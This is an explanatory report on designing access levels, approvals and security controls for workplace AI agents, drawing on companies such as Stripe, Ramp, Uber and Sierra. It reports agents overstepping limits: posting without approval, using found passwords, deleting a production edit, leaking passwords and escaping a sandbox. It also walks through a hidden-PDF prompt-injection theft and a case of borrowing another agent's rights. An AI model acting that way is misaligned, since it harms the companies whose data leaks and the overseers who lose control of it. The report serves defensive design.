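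Many settings can be left unlocked if they have a good default. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) describes a shared wrapper around all of Uber's interactive harnesses that handles installation, login, settings and cost display. The wrapper sets the model's reasoning effort to medium and uses a cheaper model for *subagents*, the helpers that a main agent starts for smaller jobs. Users can override the subagent model when a task needs a stronger one. For agents that run without a user, Uber's engineers choose the model after testing candidates on examples of the agent's real work.

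### Parts that three companies arrived at separately

Stripe, Ramp and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase each built a coding agent for internal use. LangChain's *Open SWE* (2026) compares the three agents and introduces an open-source framework based on what they have in common. All three companies run each task in an isolated cloud machine, where the agent has full permissions. They select tools deliberately instead of letting them accumulate, let staff start work from Slack, and load the relevant conversation or ticket before the agent begins. They also split large tasks among subagents or into separate steps.

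The companies differ more in how they built the harness and how they check its work:

| | Stripe | Ramp | Coinbase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Modified copy of goose | Built on the open-source OpenCode | Written from scratch |
| Machines | Its own cloud machines | Containers hosted by Modal | In-house |
| Ways to start | Slack, buttons in internal tools | Slack, web page, browser extension | Slack |
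| Checks | Local checks, shared tests, one retry | Visual check of the finished page | Groups of agents, automatic merging |

Three companies built working agents on different foundations, so the basic loop is probably the part a company can most safely copy or buy. The isolated machines and the tools require more local knowledge. However, LangChain sells agent software and worked from public descriptions. All three companies also handle money and built their agents to write code, so their agreement is weak evidence about what an accounts department needs.

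Open SWE lets a company replace the sandbox, model, tools, instructions and ways of starting a task. The company can also add *middleware*, ordinary code that runs at fixed points around the agent's loop. One piece of middleware opens a *pull request* (a proposed code change for others to review) if the agent finishes without opening one. A company could also use middleware to apply an approval rule.

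### What Uber, Ramp and Cloudflare offer

Uber offers three ways to build or use an agent. Agent Builder requires no programming; users write instructions, select individual tools from a server and can name the server the agent should use. Teams that need a production agent use a software kit, the Agent SDK, and list the agent's servers, tools and fixed inputs in a configuration file. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Uber's grocery assistant and customer support agents use the kit. Engineers who want a coding agent can choose Claude Code, Cursor or Uber's own Minion, and connect any of them to tool servers with AIFX, a command-line program.

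Agent Builder is easier to use than the kit, but *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) explains that Uber runs agents built with either one on the same internal infrastructure. A company that follows this design can let an analyst build an agent by filling in a form and still apply the checks it would apply to an engineer's agent.

Ramp has one harness for general office work and another for code. Glass, the general one, connects to an employee's tools after a single login. It builds a memory of the employee's projects and colleagues from those tools and updates it every 24 hours. A salesperson can ask it to take notes from a recorded call, add customer data and draft a reply. It can also schedule jobs, which run on the user's own laptop, according to Department of Product.

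Inspect, the coding harness, gives each session its own cloud machine, with the databases and services an engineer would have. It can run tests, read error reports and check web pages visually. Port's *Inside Ramp's software factory* adds that Inspect can also query a read-only copy of the production database with sensitive data removed. Anyone at Ramp can start a session, and a designer can do most of the work on a change before passing the session to an engineer. According to Linear's *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs*, a central team defines what the agents can access, so other teams can build automations within the same limits.

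Cloudflare's portals, described earlier, vary the tools instead of the harness, with read-only access to the code repository for finance staff and write access for engineers. Cloudflare presents this as something its administrators could set up, so it isn't evidence of how well the arrangement works. A company should set write access for each system instead of for a whole department. Making every finance tool read-only would stop finance staff from correcting invoices, which is part of their job, while giving them write access everywhere would let them change code, which they seldom need to do.

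### Stripe's Minions

Stripe's Minions, which have no connection with Uber's Minion, work without supervision from the first message to the finished code change. Engineers who want to work alongside an agent use Cursor or Claude Code instead. A typical run, as Stripe describes it, goes as follows:

1. An engineer mentions the Minions app in a Slack thread about a problem. Before the model starts, ordinary code follows likely links in the thread and fetches the tickets and documents behind them.
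2. The system assigns a *devbox*, a cloud machine of the kind Stripe's engineers use themselves. Stripe keeps a pool of them loaded with its code, so one is ready within ten seconds.
3. An agent writes the change. It receives the coding rules for the folders it is working in, because the rules for the whole codebase would fill its context.
4. Ordinary code runs quick checks for common errors and then uploads the change.
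5. Stripe's shared test system runs the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million, and applies any automatic repairs.
6. If tests still fail, the agent gets one chance to fix them. The tests then run for the second and last time.
7. The engineer reads the result. If it looks good, they open the pull request and ask another engineer to review it. If not, they can give the agent more instructions or finish the work by hand.

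Stripe calls this sequence a *blueprint*. It is a program in which some steps are agents, such as "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures", and others are ordinary code, such as "Run configured linters" and "Push changes". The agent can't skip the checks, because it doesn't decide whether they run. Running these steps as code also saves tokens. Stripe's teams can write their own blueprints, and some have done so for large code migrations that were too irregular for a simple script.

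Each Minion starts with a small selection from Toolshed, so a new user gets a usable agent without choosing from Stripe's nearly 500 tools.

Stripe limits the tests to two rounds because each round uses tokens, computing power and time, and further attempts help less and less. Port's *Inside Stripe's software factory* suggests that pressure on the test system probably mattered more than doubts about the agent, because another Stripe team has said that faster AI-driven changes strain testing. A fixed limit also stops an agent from working indefinitely on a test that it can't fix.

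By February 2026, Stripe was merging more than 1,300 pull requests a week with no human-written code. More recently, Port's *Inside the software factories of leading engineering teams* put the share at 30% of all Stripe's pull requests. These figures count only successful runs, so another company can't use them to estimate how many attempts its engineers will discard.

### Why isolation can replace confirmation prompts

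A coding agent on a laptop usually asks before it runs a risky command, because the command could delete the engineer's files or use their login to change a live system. On a devbox, the same command can damage only that machine, which Stripe can replace in seconds. The devboxes are in a test environment with no real customer data, no access to production services and no open route to the internet. Stripe therefore lets Minions run any command without asking.

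An agent's work can still leave the devbox in two ways. Its tools can reach internal systems and outside services, so Stripe has separate security controls to prevent destructive tool calls. Its code can reach production only through a pull request that a person has reviewed. The engineer judges one finished change, with test results to help, instead of approving dozens of commands whose purpose may not be clear yet.

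Isolation removes the need for permission prompts only if the machine contains nothing worth protecting. A devbox with a copy of the customer database is still a risk, because an agent could leak the data without damaging anything.

The finance team can't copy this arrangement directly, because correcting an invoice means changing the real record, while code can run on a test machine before anybody relies on it. The closest equivalent is `draft_invoice_correction`, which lets the agent prepare the whole change and leaves one decision for a manager. A company that wants fewer prompts should look for other systems where it can separate preparing a change from applying it.

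### Role, freedom and sensitivity

It is tempting to arrange access levels as a ladder from "basic" to "expert". But a ladder combines the user's role, the agent's freedom to act without approval, and the sensitivity of the systems it reaches. These don't rise together:

| Task | User's role | Agent's freedom | Sensitivity of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Minion repairs an unreliable test | Engineer | High, within the devbox | Low |
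| Inspect investigates a bug | Any Ramp employee | High, within its machine | Medium, because it can query a cleaned copy of production data |
| An agent corrects an invoice | Finance analyst | Low, because it can only save a draft | High |
| An agent looks up the travel policy | Anyone | High, because it only reads | Low |

If harnesses were ranked on a single ladder, the finance director would probably get the "expert" one because she is senior. Her agent would then run commands without asking for approval and have access to the company's most sensitive records, although she only wanted a monthly report. An engineer at the same level might get access to payroll just for being good with agents.

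The user's role should determine which systems an agent can reach, within the limits on effective permission described in the previous section. The agent's freedom to act should depend on how easily the company can detect and reverse a mistake. The case for reducing that freedom is stronger for more sensitive systems, whoever the user is.

An organisation can also give an agent more freedom as evidence about its performance accumulates. According to Port, Ramp measures how well the decisions of its financial-risk agent match those of human staff before letting the agent make more of them. The agent gains freedom only for that kind of decision.

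### Four levels for the invented company

The company with the rejected invoice could offer the following levels. The amounts and waiting periods are only examples.

| Level | Tools | Write rights | Approvals | Monthly spending cap | Entry requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Search, messaging and the read-only tools for the user's role | Messages to colleagues | None | €30 per person | A company login |
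| Draft | All tools for the user's role | Drafts of changes to company records | A second person approves each change | €150 per person | Manager's agreement and a practice exercise |
| Automate | A fixed list for one recurring task | Only the listed operations, under a service account | System owner approves the agent; a person approves its drafts | €500 per agent | Three months at Draft, a set of test cases and a second person who can take over |
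| Code | Shell, code repository and test systems in a sandbox | Anything in the sandbox, and pull requests | An engineer reviews each pull request | €600 per person | An engineering team that has agreed to review the work |

At the Ask level, the analyst can find out that a buyer replaced the purchase order. At the Draft level, her agent can prepare the correction for her manager to approve. If the same error keeps occurring, she can use Automate to build an agent that prepares corrections every night. Whether she may offer that agent to the whole company is a separate decision, which a later section covers. If the accounts website gives a confusing error message, she can use Code to reword it.

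Code gives her agent the most freedom but no access to live invoices. She can have both Draft and Code, as long as each has its own session and memory. Otherwise, supplier data from the accounts system could end up on a machine where the agent can run any program. Draft also works for other departments. A recruiter, for example, would get the same harness and approval rules with a different tool bundle.

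The entry requirement for each level should test what the company relies on the person to do there. The practice exercise for Draft could include an invoice for which the agent proposes the wrong order, to see whether the analyst notices. An Automate user needs test cases because nobody watches the agent when it runs overnight. At Code, the company relies mainly on the reviewer, so it makes more sense to make sure the reviewer has enough time than to teach every applicant to program.

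The spending cap can trigger alerts instead of cutting people off. Uber sends alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending, and a manager can quickly approve a higher tier. For the analyst at Draft, the alerts would arrive at €75, €120 and €150. Uber also sets one allowance across all interactive harnesses, so an employee doesn't get a new budget with each tool. Agents that run by themselves have separate tiers. Medisetty says this avoids strict caps while limiting runaway costs. For a scheduled agent, a hard stop at €500 is safer, because an alert may arrive at night when nobody is awake to see it.

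### Levels too weak to be useful

If the company had been more cautious and limited Ask to searching public policies, the analyst would still have to explain the rejected invoice. She might export the supplier's records and paste them into a personal chatbot, and the company would lose control of the data and have no record of what happened. In the earlier example, six analysts installed an unapproved spreadsheet server for a similar reason.

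Ramp rejected the usual practice of giving non-technical staff a simplified product. One of its principles for Glass is "Don't limit anyone's upside", so Glass hides the setup but keeps scheduled jobs, memory and the full range of integrations. This solves the problem of harnesses that are too weak, but it makes the limits on the underlying systems more important because the harness restricts little.

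An agent can be useful even with strict limits on the data it can access. Ramp Research, an agent that answers business questions in Slack, has no access to personal information. Port reports that the agent's channel received 1,476 questions in its first four weeks, compared with 66 in the help channel it replaced. The difference suggests that staff had many questions they weren't willing to bother a colleague with, though it doesn't show how many of the agent's answers were right.

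Refused calls can help a company find access levels that are too narrow. Silverlock recommends considering wider permissions when the same refusal keeps occurring in failed tasks and the system's owner agrees that the task needs the access. Frequent refusals alone aren't enough, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Employees who have given up on the harness don't generate refusals, so the company should also ask them what they use instead.

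A slow upgrade process has much the same effect as an access level that allows too little. If moving from Ask to Draft takes three weeks, the analyst will find another way to fix her invoice in the meantime.

### Temporary rights that never lapse

The analyst's manager goes on holiday for two weeks in August, and an administrator gives the analyst the right to approve corrections. Nobody removes the right when the manager returns. In November, the analyst can still approve corrections that her own agent drafted, so the Draft level's approval rule no longer ensures that a second person checks them.

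Extra permissions don't cause errors, so nobody has a reason to notice them. The company can keep them from lingering by requiring an end date for every exception and having software remove it on that date. Renewal should require a new request, so that anyone who forgets to renew will have too little access and will complain.

Silverlock goes further and ties permissions to the task. Somebody defines a template in advance, which might allow an agent reconciling accounts to read two ledgers and post to one channel. Each run then receives a credential that covers only those operations and expires when the task ends, or after ten minutes in one example. If the agent needs anything else, a person has to authorise a new task.

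Short-lived credentials don't fix a template that is too broad, because every new run receives the same unnecessary rights. The company still has to review unused permissions, as the previous section described. Silverlock's design is a proposal, without results from a company that has used all of it. Expiry dates for individual staff are a much smaller project, and most companies could start there.

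### Borrowing a stronger agent

Suppose a trainee has only the Ask level, and the nightly invoice agent also accepts requests in the finance team's Slack channel. The trainee's agent can't draft corrections, but it can send messages. It asks the nightly agent to correct an invoice, and the nightly agent does so under its own service account. The trainee can now do most of what the Draft level allows without the manager's agreement or the practice exercise. The trainee's agent can find this route while trying to finish a task, even if the trainee has no bad intent.

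Uber ran into a related problem with its agents. An engineer asks one agent about an alert, that agent passes the investigation to a second, and a third opens a pull request to change the alert's threshold. The pull request shows only the third agent, so a reviewer can't tell who asked for the change. Mathew and colleagues solved this by issuing a new token at each step. Every token lists the engineer and all the agents involved so far, works only for the next recipient and expires within minutes. Before issuing a token, a central service checks that the program requesting it hosts the agent it names. Nearly all token exchanges take less than 40 milliseconds, and thousands of Uber's agents use the system.

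Unlike the standard token exchange from the previous section, Uber's version lets the gateway consider the whole chain when it decides on access. But the chain is only a list of names, and it doesn't reduce anybody's permissions unless the company writes a rule that uses it. Silverlock's rule sets one upper limit when the task starts and applies it to every agent that works on the task. The nightly agent could then look up the trainee's invoice but not draft the correction, and a colleague with the Draft level would have to start a new task.

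A request sent as a message or ticket can lose its link to the person who made it, because it carries text and no token. The nightly agent should therefore treat each message as a new request and look up the access level of the person behind it. If the message comes from another agent and the nightly agent can't identify a person behind it, it should do nothing beyond harmless reading. Stripe keeps a person involved at a similar point. When its test system finds an unreliable test, software creates a ticket with a button that starts a Minion and leaves the button for an engineer to press.

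Shared sessions can also give people more access than their own level allows. Open SWE passes new Slack messages to an agent that is already working, and Ramp lets colleagues join each other's Inspect sessions. If the analyst starts a session at the Draft level and the trainee joins, the trainee can direct an agent that has the analyst's rights. The harness could let the trainee watch but not type, or reduce the session to the Ask level while the trainee is taking part.

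### Wide access or trained staff only

Ramp provides the best evidence that staff outside engineering will use powerful harnesses. According to Ramp's *How to get your company AI pilled* (2026), 84% of employees use coding agents every week, and non-engineers start 12% of human-initiated pull requests, or thousands a month. InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* reports that Ramp didn't make Inspect compulsory. But Inspect's share of merged pull requests rose from about 30% soon after its launch in November 2025 to about 75% in May 2026. The French health insurer Alan lets 80% of its employees ship code through a single agent behind a gateway, according to Port. The evidence from Stripe is thinner, since Port found only one interview remark about product managers and designers using Minions.

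These figures measure how much people use the agents, not whether a salesperson's change is as good as an engineer's or how long somebody spent correcting it. Linear reports that Ramp's bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing it. If fifty non-engineers each submit two pull requests a week, and each request takes twenty minutes to review, the reviews take more than 33 hours, which is most of one engineer's working week.

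Companies can reduce this burden without closing access. Ramp has a separate model review each pull request first, which cut the wait for useful comments from hours to minutes. Uber limits how many automated maintenance changes its engineers get on a Monday, because spare computing power at the weekend doesn't give them more time to read. Uber's Minion also attaches a table of the checks it has run, with screenshots, so the reviewer doesn't have to start from scratch.

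The argument for requiring training is that people who can't judge an agent's work will approve its mistakes. Ramp is sceptical of workshops and thinks people learn more from suggestions while they work, so Glass recommends skills based on an employee's role and recent activity. That may well be a better way to teach people to use an agent, but it is less convincing as preparation for approving payments. Approvers need to recognise errors that look plausible, and the company would prefer that they not learn this from real mistakes.

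The invented company should therefore open Ask to everyone at once, and require little more than the practice exercise for Draft, since a second person checks the result. It should open Code one department at a time, as engineering teams agree to review the work. Automate should have the strictest entry rules of the four. Its agents have fewer tools than a coding agent, but a mistake in the analyst's nightly agent can appear in two hundred drafts before she arrives at work.

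## Limiting damage from mistakes and attacks

If the nightly agent puts the wrong order number on two hundred drafts, the gateway will allow them all, because the agent has permission to save drafts. A permission check covers one call at a time. It can't detect that a permitted call is a mistake, or that several permitted calls together do something the company would never have approved.

Attackers can exploit this. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice as a PDF containing text that a person can't see on the page but the agent reads with the rest. The text tells the agent to collect the company's contracts with rival suppliers and email the prices to an outside address. The analyst asks why the accounts system rejected the invoice, and her agent makes three calls:

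| Call | Why the gateway allows it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Analysts handle invoices | The attacker's text enters the context |
| Read the rivals' contracts | Analysts check prices against contracts | Confidential prices enter the context |
| Email an outside address | Analysts write to suppliers | The prices leave the company |

All three calls are within the agent's effective permission. The theft needs text from an outsider, confidential data and a way to send data out, all in one session, so removing any one of them prevents it. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

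### How the harm starts

The hidden text is an example of *prompt injection*, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a document, message or tool result as an instruction. Prompt injection works because the model receives the user's request and the supplier's document as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which parts to obey. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates a similar theft on a real product, the workplace agent Rovo, made by the software company Atlassian. Rovo leaked tickets and internal documents to an attacker, despite controls that let an organisation restrict the agent's web searches.

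*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included a browser agent and an agent's stored memory. Criminals are now developing their own tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

Tool poisoning, described earlier, can have the same effect without any document. Text in a currency converter's description could change how the agent uses the accounts tools, even if the agent never calls the converter.

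A compromised tool server is harder to notice because it can do what the agent asked and something else too. An uncompromised server can also have a flaw that lets outsiders misuse it. Google, JPMorgan, the French government's digital department and others all fixed the same flaw, *server-side request forgery*, in their MCP servers, according to a researcher cited in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). It lets a caller make a server send requests to addresses the caller chooses, which may include internal systems the caller can't reach directly. A company can reduce this risk by allowing each server to contact only a short list of addresses.

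Agents can also cause damage by error, without any attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two kinds of error. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect. One user at Anthropic asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

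Small faults can set off such behaviour. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, and its count doesn't show how often such errors occur, but it does show that they are no longer isolated.

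### Three incidents

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer publicly without the engineer's approval, and the answer was wrong. An employee followed it, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. The Information first reported the incident from internal documents. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, said that nobody had mishandled user data, and resolved the problem. Meta's spokesperson said that the agent had only posted a reply and that the engineer who acted on it could have made other checks.

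That defence is fair, but it shows that a message can do as much damage as a change to a system. At the invented company's Ask level, agents can send messages to colleagues without approval. The harness should at least show the user any post to a large group before publishing it.

In the second incident, the mistake was a vendor's. Asana, which makes project-management software, released a tool server on 1 May 2025 with a bug that could show one customer's data to users at other customers. UpGuard (2025) reports that Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline the same day, fixed the bug, and notified customers on 16 June. The exposed data could have included project details, discussions and uploaded files, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug. It let customers request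 their logs and had them reconnect manually so that each could decide when to resume.

A customer with perfect internal permissions would still have been exposed, because the fault was in how Asana separated its customers from one another. A customer's main protection was to have connected only the projects its agents needed.

In the third case, the server itself was malicious. Somebody published a package called `postmark-mcp`, which let agents send email and appeared to come from the email service Postmark. Postmark, which had no part in it, says the impostor built trust over 15 versions, then added code that secretly copied every email to an outside server. Postmark told users to delete the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords they had sent by email. The security company Snyk warned that tool servers "typically run with high trust and broad permissions"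 (quoted in The Hacker News, *First Malicious MCP Server Found*, 2025).

The agent behaved correctly, sending the email the user asked for. The hash check described earlier might not have helped, because the attacker could change the code without changing the tool's definition. Pinning the reviewed version would have kept the new code out, and so would a network rule that let the server contact only Postmark.

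None of the three incidents involved prompt injection, so defending only against hidden instructions would not have prevented them. Three incidents are too few to show which cause is most common.

### Keeping data away from the agent

According to persistent.info, Sierra's engineers think the best way to stop an agent from misusing sensitive data is to never give it that data. For example, when an agent asks their summary tool, described earlier, about one customer, a separate model rewrites the question to exclude requests for sensitive details, and the agent receives only a summary.

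If hidden text has already taken over the calling agent, the agent can still send a malicious question, but the attack works only if the question is still malicious after it is rewritten. The summary is the weak point because the model that writes it has to read the raw records. That model could include a sensitive detail by mistake or follow an instruction hidden in the records.

The company can avoid that weakness when checking the invoice, because the agent doesn't need to see the contract to check a price. A tool called `price_matches_contract` could compare the two figures in ordinary code and return only "yes" or "no". An agent misled by hidden text couldn't extract a contract clause from this tool, though it might eventually find the contract price by calling the tool thousands of times with different figures. A rate limit would prevent that. Sierra's method is better for open questions,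 which a fixed set of answers can't cover.

Uber automatically redacts personal information from tool outputs, as described earlier, so it does not have to design a new tool for each case. Cloudflare's administrators can block personal data in the other direction, before it reaches particular tool servers. This helps when an agent has a legitimate need for the data but an outside vendor does not.

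Both methods suit data with a recognisable form, such as phone numbers. A contract price looks like any other number, so redaction wouldn't have protected the rival suppliers. Neither company has published how much its filters miss.

### Limiting what a session can combine

Sierra's engineers often build agents for several customers, and they worried that an agent might read one customer's internal procedures and reuse them for another. Sierra's production systems keep customers' data separate, but its gateway also reaches Slack channels, documents and one-off analyses, which have no labels showing whose data they contain. Blocking those sources would have made the gateway much less useful.

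The engineers built a system that tags each tool response with a customer, if there is one, and a level of sensitivity. It works in three stages:

1. Ordinary code builds a list of customers that the response may be about.
2. A fast model narrows the list.
3. A slower model decides which customer the data concerns, if any, and how sensitive it is.

Suppose an agent retrieves a Slack thread that contains the names of three customers. The fast model might drop one because its name is also an ordinary word. The slower model then finds that the thread describes the second customer's refund procedure and mentions the third only in passing. The gateway tags the response as sensitive data about the second customer. If the agent later requests sensitive data about another customer in the same session, the gateway blocks the request. Running the fast model first saves money because the slower model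 has to check only a few candidates.

Sierra also logs all the customer data that agents access. Users sometimes have a good reason to combine data from different customers, for example when one fault affects several of them, and the slower model still raises some false alarms. A user can therefore approve an exception, but only outside the agent's session, because an agent that could click the approval button itself would eventually do so.

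Sierra's legal and compliance teams agreed to let the whole company use the gateway because of the tagging system. In the week after the engineers built it, weekly use rose from 12% of employees to 54%, although the number of connected services also doubled. Sierra hasn't published the system's error rates. The first stage is probably the most fragile, because later stages can't add a customer it missed, such as one staff know by a nickname. An employee can also copy text from one session to another by hand.

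The invented company could tag sessions by supplier and add a rule about outside communication:

```
if session has read text from outsiders
and session has read confidential data:
    hold every outside message for approval
```

The first two calls in the attack would meet both conditions, so the gateway would hold the email. But the rule would also hold ordinary replies to suppliers whenever the agent had consulted a contract, and the analyst would soon approve them without reading them.

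A narrower design would cause fewer interruptions. The company could replace the general email tool with `reply_to_supplier`, which has no recipient field and uses the address in the supplier's record. It could also limit each session to one supplier's data. Hidden text could then at worst make the agent send a supplier its own contract. The one-supplier limit is essential because the supplier receiving the reply may be the attacker.

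Besides sending email, an agent can pass data to outsiders by opening a web address that contains the data or by writing a comment that they can read. The company has to list every tool that can send data out, including web search.

### Blocking writes and keeping changes reversible

Besides using read-only defaults such as Cloudflare's, a company can block writes at the gateway. Uber does this for critical services and, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, logs the writes it allows. Unlike a role's permissions, a gateway block can apply to everybody. The finance director may have the right to change a supplier's bank details, but the company can still stop all agents, including hers, from doing so.

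The company should, where possible, limit agents to changes it can undo. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped months of work on a finished season. A tool that moved files to a holding area for thirty days would have been just as useful for clearing space. The company should also keep its backups where the agent's login can't reach them and practise restoring from them.

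### What sandboxes can and can't contain

A sandbox restricts the files, credentials and network addresses available to code that an agent runs. The coding assistant that leaked passwords could not have done so from a sandbox that contained no live passwords. Stripe's isolated machines, described in the previous section, rely on the same principle.

It is hard to keep the sandbox closed while the agent does useful work. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. The invoice agent, for example, could run in a perfect sandbox and still email the contracts, because its email tool is meant to send data outside the sandbox.

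Sandboxes can also fail through ordinary misconfiguration. In August 2026, Freestone reported that an AI security test had reached real companies' systems because of a mistake in a name (*AI Test Targeted Real Companies After Naming Error*).

WorkOS, which makes infrastructure software for developers, was the victim of such a failure in October. It discovered that somebody had retrieved customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool. A researcher then came forward and said that an AI agent for testing security had escaped its sandbox during an evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), which summarises the company's bulletin, dates the first access to 25 October and the bulk retrieval to 30 October. WorkOS noticed an unusual number of queries that day, traced them to the tool and removed public access to it.

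The explanation about the sandbox comes from the researcher, but the lesson for WorkOS doesn't depend on it. An internal tool was reachable from the internet, and the first access wasn't discovered for five days. A company should therefore block unnecessary outside connections both at the network and in the sandbox's own settings, and set an alert for unusual volumes of reads.

### Which actions should wait for a person

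Pinterest requires human approval before any sensitive or expensive action. The agent proposes the action, and a person approves or rejects it, sometimes as part of a batch. Wang explains that automated actions can affect more than the same tools would in a person's hands. A finance department could turn this rule into a list by asking whether it can undo each action:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Control |
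|---|---|---|
| Save a draft correction | Yes, by deleting the draft | None |
| Apply a correction | Yes, if the system keeps the old version | A second person approves |
| Post to a company-wide forum | Only partly, since people may act on it | The user confirms the text |
| Email confidential data to an outsider | No | Block, or a second person approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Only until the next payment | No agent may do it |

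MCP has a feature called *elicitation* that lets a tool server put a question to the user in the middle of a call. Pinterest's agents use it before dangerous actions, such as overwriting data in a table. For the invoice, it could work as follows:

1. The agent calls a tool that would overwrite forty order numbers.
2. Before making the change, the server returns a question and a description of the answers it accepts.
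3. The harness shows the question to the analyst.
4. Her answer goes back to the server, which completes or cancels the operation.

The server can also request missing information from the user. GitHub's *Building smarter interactions with MCP elicitation* shows a game server that lets the player choose a difficulty instead of assuming "medium". If two open orders could replace the old one, the accounts server could prompt the analyst to choose instead of leaving the agent to guess.

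Elicitation reaches the person using the agent, so it can't replace approval by a second person. It also needs a harness that supports it and somebody to answer. If nobody is available, for example at 3 a.m., the server should cancel the change or save a draft.

The accounts server should fill in the text of the question from its own records, with the old order, the new order and the amount. If the agent writes the explanation and has made a mistake, it will probably justify the mistake persuasively.

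### What people do with approval prompts

Every approval takes time. Before Sierra moved its agents to the cloud, engineers could return from lunch and find that an agent had waited an hour for them, according to Sierra's *Agency*. People also stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of them.

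That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

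Anthropic also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a language model checks each action in place of the user. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode caught 937 of the commands, or 89%. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the human reviewer would have caught 943, only six more. However, the testers were using an artificial environment and might have been more careful with their own company's systems. They were also approving single commands in the middle of other work, which is different from a manager reviewing finished corrections.

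People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A plan gives them more to disagree with, so the two rates don't directly measure care, but they support asking for one decision on a complete piece of work. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding, but personally checks each review that an agent writes of a colleague's code.

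The invented company can test its approvers by copying the experiment. Each month, it could put a few wrong corrections that the accounts system can't apply in the manager's queue and count how many she rejects. If she approves most of them, the company needs fewer approvals or a better screen, and shouldn't count her approval as a safeguard until it has made one of those changes.

### How well automatic checks work

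Auto mode has two parts. One scans tool results for hidden instructions and adds a warning before the agent receives the results. The other checks the agent's actions, first with a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then with slower reasoning about whatever the filter flagged. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Text hidden in tool results therefore can't reach the checker directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decisions.

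In the invoice attack, the checker would receive the analyst's question about a rejected invoice and then a call that would email contract prices to a stranger. It could block that call without reading the supplier's PDF.

Anthropic has published several tests of the system from 2026:

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
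| Overeager actions | 52 real cases | Missed 17% |
| Data theft | 1,000 artificial attempts | Missed 5.7% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Missed 12% before improvements and 7% after |
| Prompt injection, by Trajectory Labs | 72 scenarios, ten attempts each, against three Claude models | None of 720 attempts succeeded against any model |

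The 52 real cases are a small sample, but they are the most relevant to everyday work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, it treated the request "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the checker's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

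The impressive prompt injection result is weak evidence for auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same Claude models without any permission checks. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded without checks and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, so the reviewer stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

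The researchers also repeated the attacks, but only 72 were different. If 4% of all such attacks worked, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that all 72 failed. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the current one. Anthropic commissioned the test and sells the product that came out best. The company says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

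All of these tests concern coding, and the invented company has no comparable figures for invoices. It should therefore use an automatic checker to reduce the number of prompts, but still require a second person to approve changes to financial records. It should also choose the mode itself, because Anthropic is making auto mode the default across its products. Administrators can fix the mode for the whole organisation and add actions that the checker must never allow.

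### What remains unprotected

Hidden text in an invoice can mislead an agent without requesting anything suspicious, for example by stating that order 7731 replaces the closed one. If order 7731 is open and belongs to the same supplier, `draft_invoice_correction` will accept it. The analyst did request a correction, so there is nothing for an automatic checker to flag, and the manager will see a plausible number. The only reliable defence is to take the replacement order from the procurement system, not the invoice, so somebody has to decide in advance which source to trust for each field.

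An agent's memory can let an attack get around limits that apply to a single session. If the agent saves the supplier's text as a useful note, it may follow the instruction a week later, in a session where it never opened the invoice. For those limits to still apply, the gateway's tags would have to stay attached to the note. A system that tags only tool responses won't do that unless the agent also accesses its memory through a tool.

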